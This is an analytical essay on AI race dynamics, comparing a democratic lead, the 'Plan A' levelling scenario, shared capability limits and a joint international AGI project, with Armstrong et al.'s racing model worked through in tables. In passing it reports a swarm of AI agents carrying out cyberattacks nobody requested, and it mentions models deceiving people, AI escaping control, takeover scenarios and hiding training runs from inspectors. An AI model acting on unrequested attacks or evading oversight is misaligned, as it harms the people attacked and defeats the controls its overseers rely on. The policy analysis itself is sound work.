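*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment that assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The assumption matters because this loss would take years, during which voters could tax AI companies, spread their ownership more widely or keep people in important posts. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for people to resist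 as the need to do so grew. They propose some ways to slow the process but think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

International competition makes it harder to protect citizens' influence by slowing automation. A government that did so could fall behind a rival that didn't, and officials who feared a decisive foreign lead might regard that influence as nonessential.

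## Is it safer to widen the lead or to keep rivals level?

A country far ahead of its rivals can slow down to protect its citizens' influence or make its AI safer without being overtaken. But the lead also gives whoever controls it more power over everyone else. If rivals stay level, none of them can dominate, but the fear of falling behind gives each a reason to skimp on safety.

### Trading safety for speed

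*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

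| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Here e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice. The level of safety then depends on the number of teams, n, and on what they know about one another.

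| What the teams know | Safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability, even their own | μ / (en) |
| Only their own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e for the winner, where Δ is its lead over the second team |

The last formula gives the simplest argument for a wide lead. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That would give the follower almost a 30 percent chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader wins. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by making disaster certain. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 percent. With a lead of 0.8 it would be 20 percent, and with a lead of 1 the leader could be completely safe.

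The next table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means the most capable team could be ahead by up to twice as much as any team can gain by abandoning safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

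More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many others.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a cut would make any difference. But sharing information can build trust. With two hostile teams, learning each other's capability raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent, but if it also halved their enmity, the risk would fall to 23 percent.

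A wide lead looks safer in the model partly because of its simplifying assumptions. A leader with time to spare always uses it to improve safety rather than to extend the lead. The payoffs cover only the teams, which excludes the harm to everyone else if the winner uses a safe AI to rule them. Finishing second earns nothing, so trailing teams are more willing to take risks than they would be if leads in AI turned out to be temporary.

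### The case for a democratic lead

The strongest argument for a wide lead is that the leader could use it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the whole internet.

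Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't deceive people or act in the world well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants to gain that time without giving up the American lead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

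Anthropic took a similar position after the 2025 AI summit in Paris, when it said that keeping democracies in the lead should be one of three central subjects at the next summit. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Democracies can do both only if they are far enough ahead to have time to be careful.

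Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If they stopped, China would catch up in six months. If they halved their speed, China would catch up in a year, and the companies would have made six months' progress by then. Either way, they would have six extra months for safety work. They might gain more in practice, because a follower that relies on copying slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

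The American lead over China in AI is probably nine months at most, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. He therefore needs either a wider lead or China's cooperation, and he seeks both. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for talks with China on AI safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. It rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

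A national lead also doesn't give any one company time to spare. If Anthropic alone slowed down by six months, it would probably fall behind OpenAI. So Amodei's plan includes common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

### Does a Chinese lead mean Chinese domination?

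Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts that a better model leads to military domination without showing how. The United States could have the AI model that is best at mathematics while China had AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

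He also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This objection is less persuasive because the passage he quotes covers both possibilities.

The objection about domination is more important because Amodei's limit on slowing down depends on it. If a Chinese lead of a few months wouldn't let China dominate anyone, the United States could slow down by more than its own lead and accept being behind for a while. If it would, an equal American lead would look just as threatening to China. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

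Other critics think that slowing down at all is the mistake, including Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The case for a lead also assumes that the leader will use it well. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safe practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best when the company is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

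Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but notes that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Even a leader that made its AI perfectly safe would hold the power that a coup could exploit.

### The case for levelling

Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040: Plan A*, argue against relying on a leader. Their co-authors include Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that secrecy could make a lead decisive. They don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily if it has one. If its AI turned out to be safe anyway, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, and some of the options this gave them would amount to taking over the world.

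Their alternative is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The companies then advance together, slowly enough for safety work to keep pace. Public research also lets every government see what the others' companies are doing.

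The deal also creates "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country's computing power is vulnerable to the others. A country that broke the deal could lose the chips it needed to benefit from cheating. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that the countries agree to it and can watch one another's research.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, level rivals take risks because cutting safety lets them win. Plan A would avoid this, the most dangerous feature of the race in the model. If a deal stopped anyone from gaining speed by cutting safety, being level would no longer be dangerous.

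### Could countries verify Plan A?

The deal would have to last 11 years, and cheating would probably get easier over that time. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds a year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000. A forbidden model that needed 100,000 chips in 2029 would need only one by 2040. The trend is unlikely to last that long, and limits on experiments would slow it. But even if efficiency improved at half that rate, the model would need only about 240 chips, which would fit in a single room and be harder for inspectors to find than a giant data centre.

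Publishing all research would let a secret project use every improvement without having to discover it. But the permitted models would improve too, so a cheater would have to build something well beyond the 2029 frontier to gain an advantage.

If rivals started level, that would also limit what a cheater could gain. Suppose a deal limits each rival to one unit of progress a month, and one of them secretly makes three. If the others discover this after six months, the cheater will be 12 units ahead. If they then use their much larger supply of chips to advance by six units a month, they will catch up in four months. So the cheater would be ahead for ten months, and its rivals wouldn't know for the first six. Ten months might be too short to build an army of robots but long enough for an intelligence explosion.

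The threat to destroy compute is weakest against this kind of cheating, because other countries can't strike a project that inspectors can't find. They could still punish the cheater by destroying its known data centres, and that might deter it if it expected them to discover the project eventually.

If the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be worse than the one the deal had replaced. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ at 2 and enmity (e) at 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 42 percent chance of disaster, and 24 such teams have a 92 percent chance. Years of cooperation might reduce enmity, but even half as much would leave the 24 teams with an 84 percent chance. The model is too simple for these figures to be reliable, but Plan A would create the conditions that are dangerous in the model and rely on the deal to make them harmless.

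The United States would also have to give up its lead, which it would do only if it feared the race more than it valued being first. Larsen and colleagues present the plan as a recommendation, and even in their scenario governments carry it out imperfectly and only just in time. They wrote the plan as a story because they think many AI policies look workable until someone tries to describe step by step how they would succeed. Writing it this way can expose gaps in the plan but doesn't show how likely governments are to follow it.

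### Shared limits on capability

Competitors could instead keep their research private and agree on how capable AI may become. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* expanded this into a proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI said that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and that pausing training and testing of its best models in September had hurt its competitive position. It has also written that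 it prefers a future in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest.

A limit would tend to bring rivals level even if nobody intended it to. If the leader reached the limit six months before its rival and had to wait six months for it to rise, the rival would have caught up by then. A company or country outside the agreement could overtake them both. An agreement among American companies would therefore face the same constraint as Amodei's plan, because they could wait only as long as their lead over China allowed.

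Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a rising limit can still hold companies back if someone independent decides when to raise it. But OpenAI hasn't proposed anyone to do that.

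Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the two scales directly.

A limit on loss would also leave out everything a model learns after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

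Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. That delay would be useful, but it would probably be shorter in practice because companies would work harder on whatever the limit didn't cover.

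Limits on several measures at once would be harder to get around, but outsiders would have to check them. Amodei proposes independent evaluators who work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report that a company has crossed a limit but can't make it stop. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by proposing legislation that would require evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

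### A joint international project

Countries could also stop racing by building AGI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what such a project should look like if an intelligence explosion could turn the first AGI project into a world government. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board would in effect decide what happened to everyone else.

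Forethought prefers a coalition of democratic governments to a private company or a single country, because the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. A coalition could also include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside. Its rules would expire after a fixed period, as the original rules of the satellite consortium Intelsat did, so that members could design something better later.

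Each country would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries didn't have far more power per person than large ones. Votes based on current population would be dangerous, because a country might create enormous numbers of digital citizens to take control.

The proposal leaves out most of the world's governments, including China's. Forethought argues that a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and that a wider membership could make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

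It also argues that including more people matters less after a certain point. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This argument makes sense if the aim is to include a wide range of moral views, since a few hundred million people may already hold most of them. It is much less reassuring to anyone left out. If what matters is the share of humanity with a say, 100 million people are just over 1 percent, and nearly all of the gain comes from including the rest.

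A joint project ends the race between its members but may intensify the one with outsiders. Forethought expects excluded countries to consider stealing the model, cutting corners on safety or launching an attack. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises face the commitment problem, because the coalition could break them once it became overwhelmingly strong. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and doesn't claim that a multilateral project is best overall.

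### Which facts would favour each option?

Part of the disagreement is about values. Suppose a wide lead guarantees safe AI but leaves one country dominant, while a close race leaves power shared but has only a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The wide lead is better if a world with one dominant country is worth more than half as much as a world of shared power. If a deal between the rivals raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 90 percent, a world with one dominant country would have to be worth more than 90 percent as much. Someone might believe it is if they expect the winner to be a stable democracy, but wouldn't if they expect a dictator.

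The rest of the disagreement depends on facts that people could learn more about.

| Option | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Widen the democratic lead | Safety work needs months and not years, leaders spend their spare time on it, and rivals don't attack in response |
| Plan A | Inspectors can find small secret projects, and a cheater can't gain a decisive advantage before they do |
| Shared limits | Outsiders can measure dangerous capabilities that develop after pretraining, and governments punish violations |
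| Joint project | The first AGI project would dominate anyway, and outsiders believe its promises |

A government could cheaply test the assumption about inspectors by hiding a training run of known size in its own country and seeing whether they found it. If inspectors repeatedly failed to find even large runs, Plan A would be hard to defend. International limits would also lose much of their appeal, though evaluators inside companies could still enforce limits on developers that let them in.
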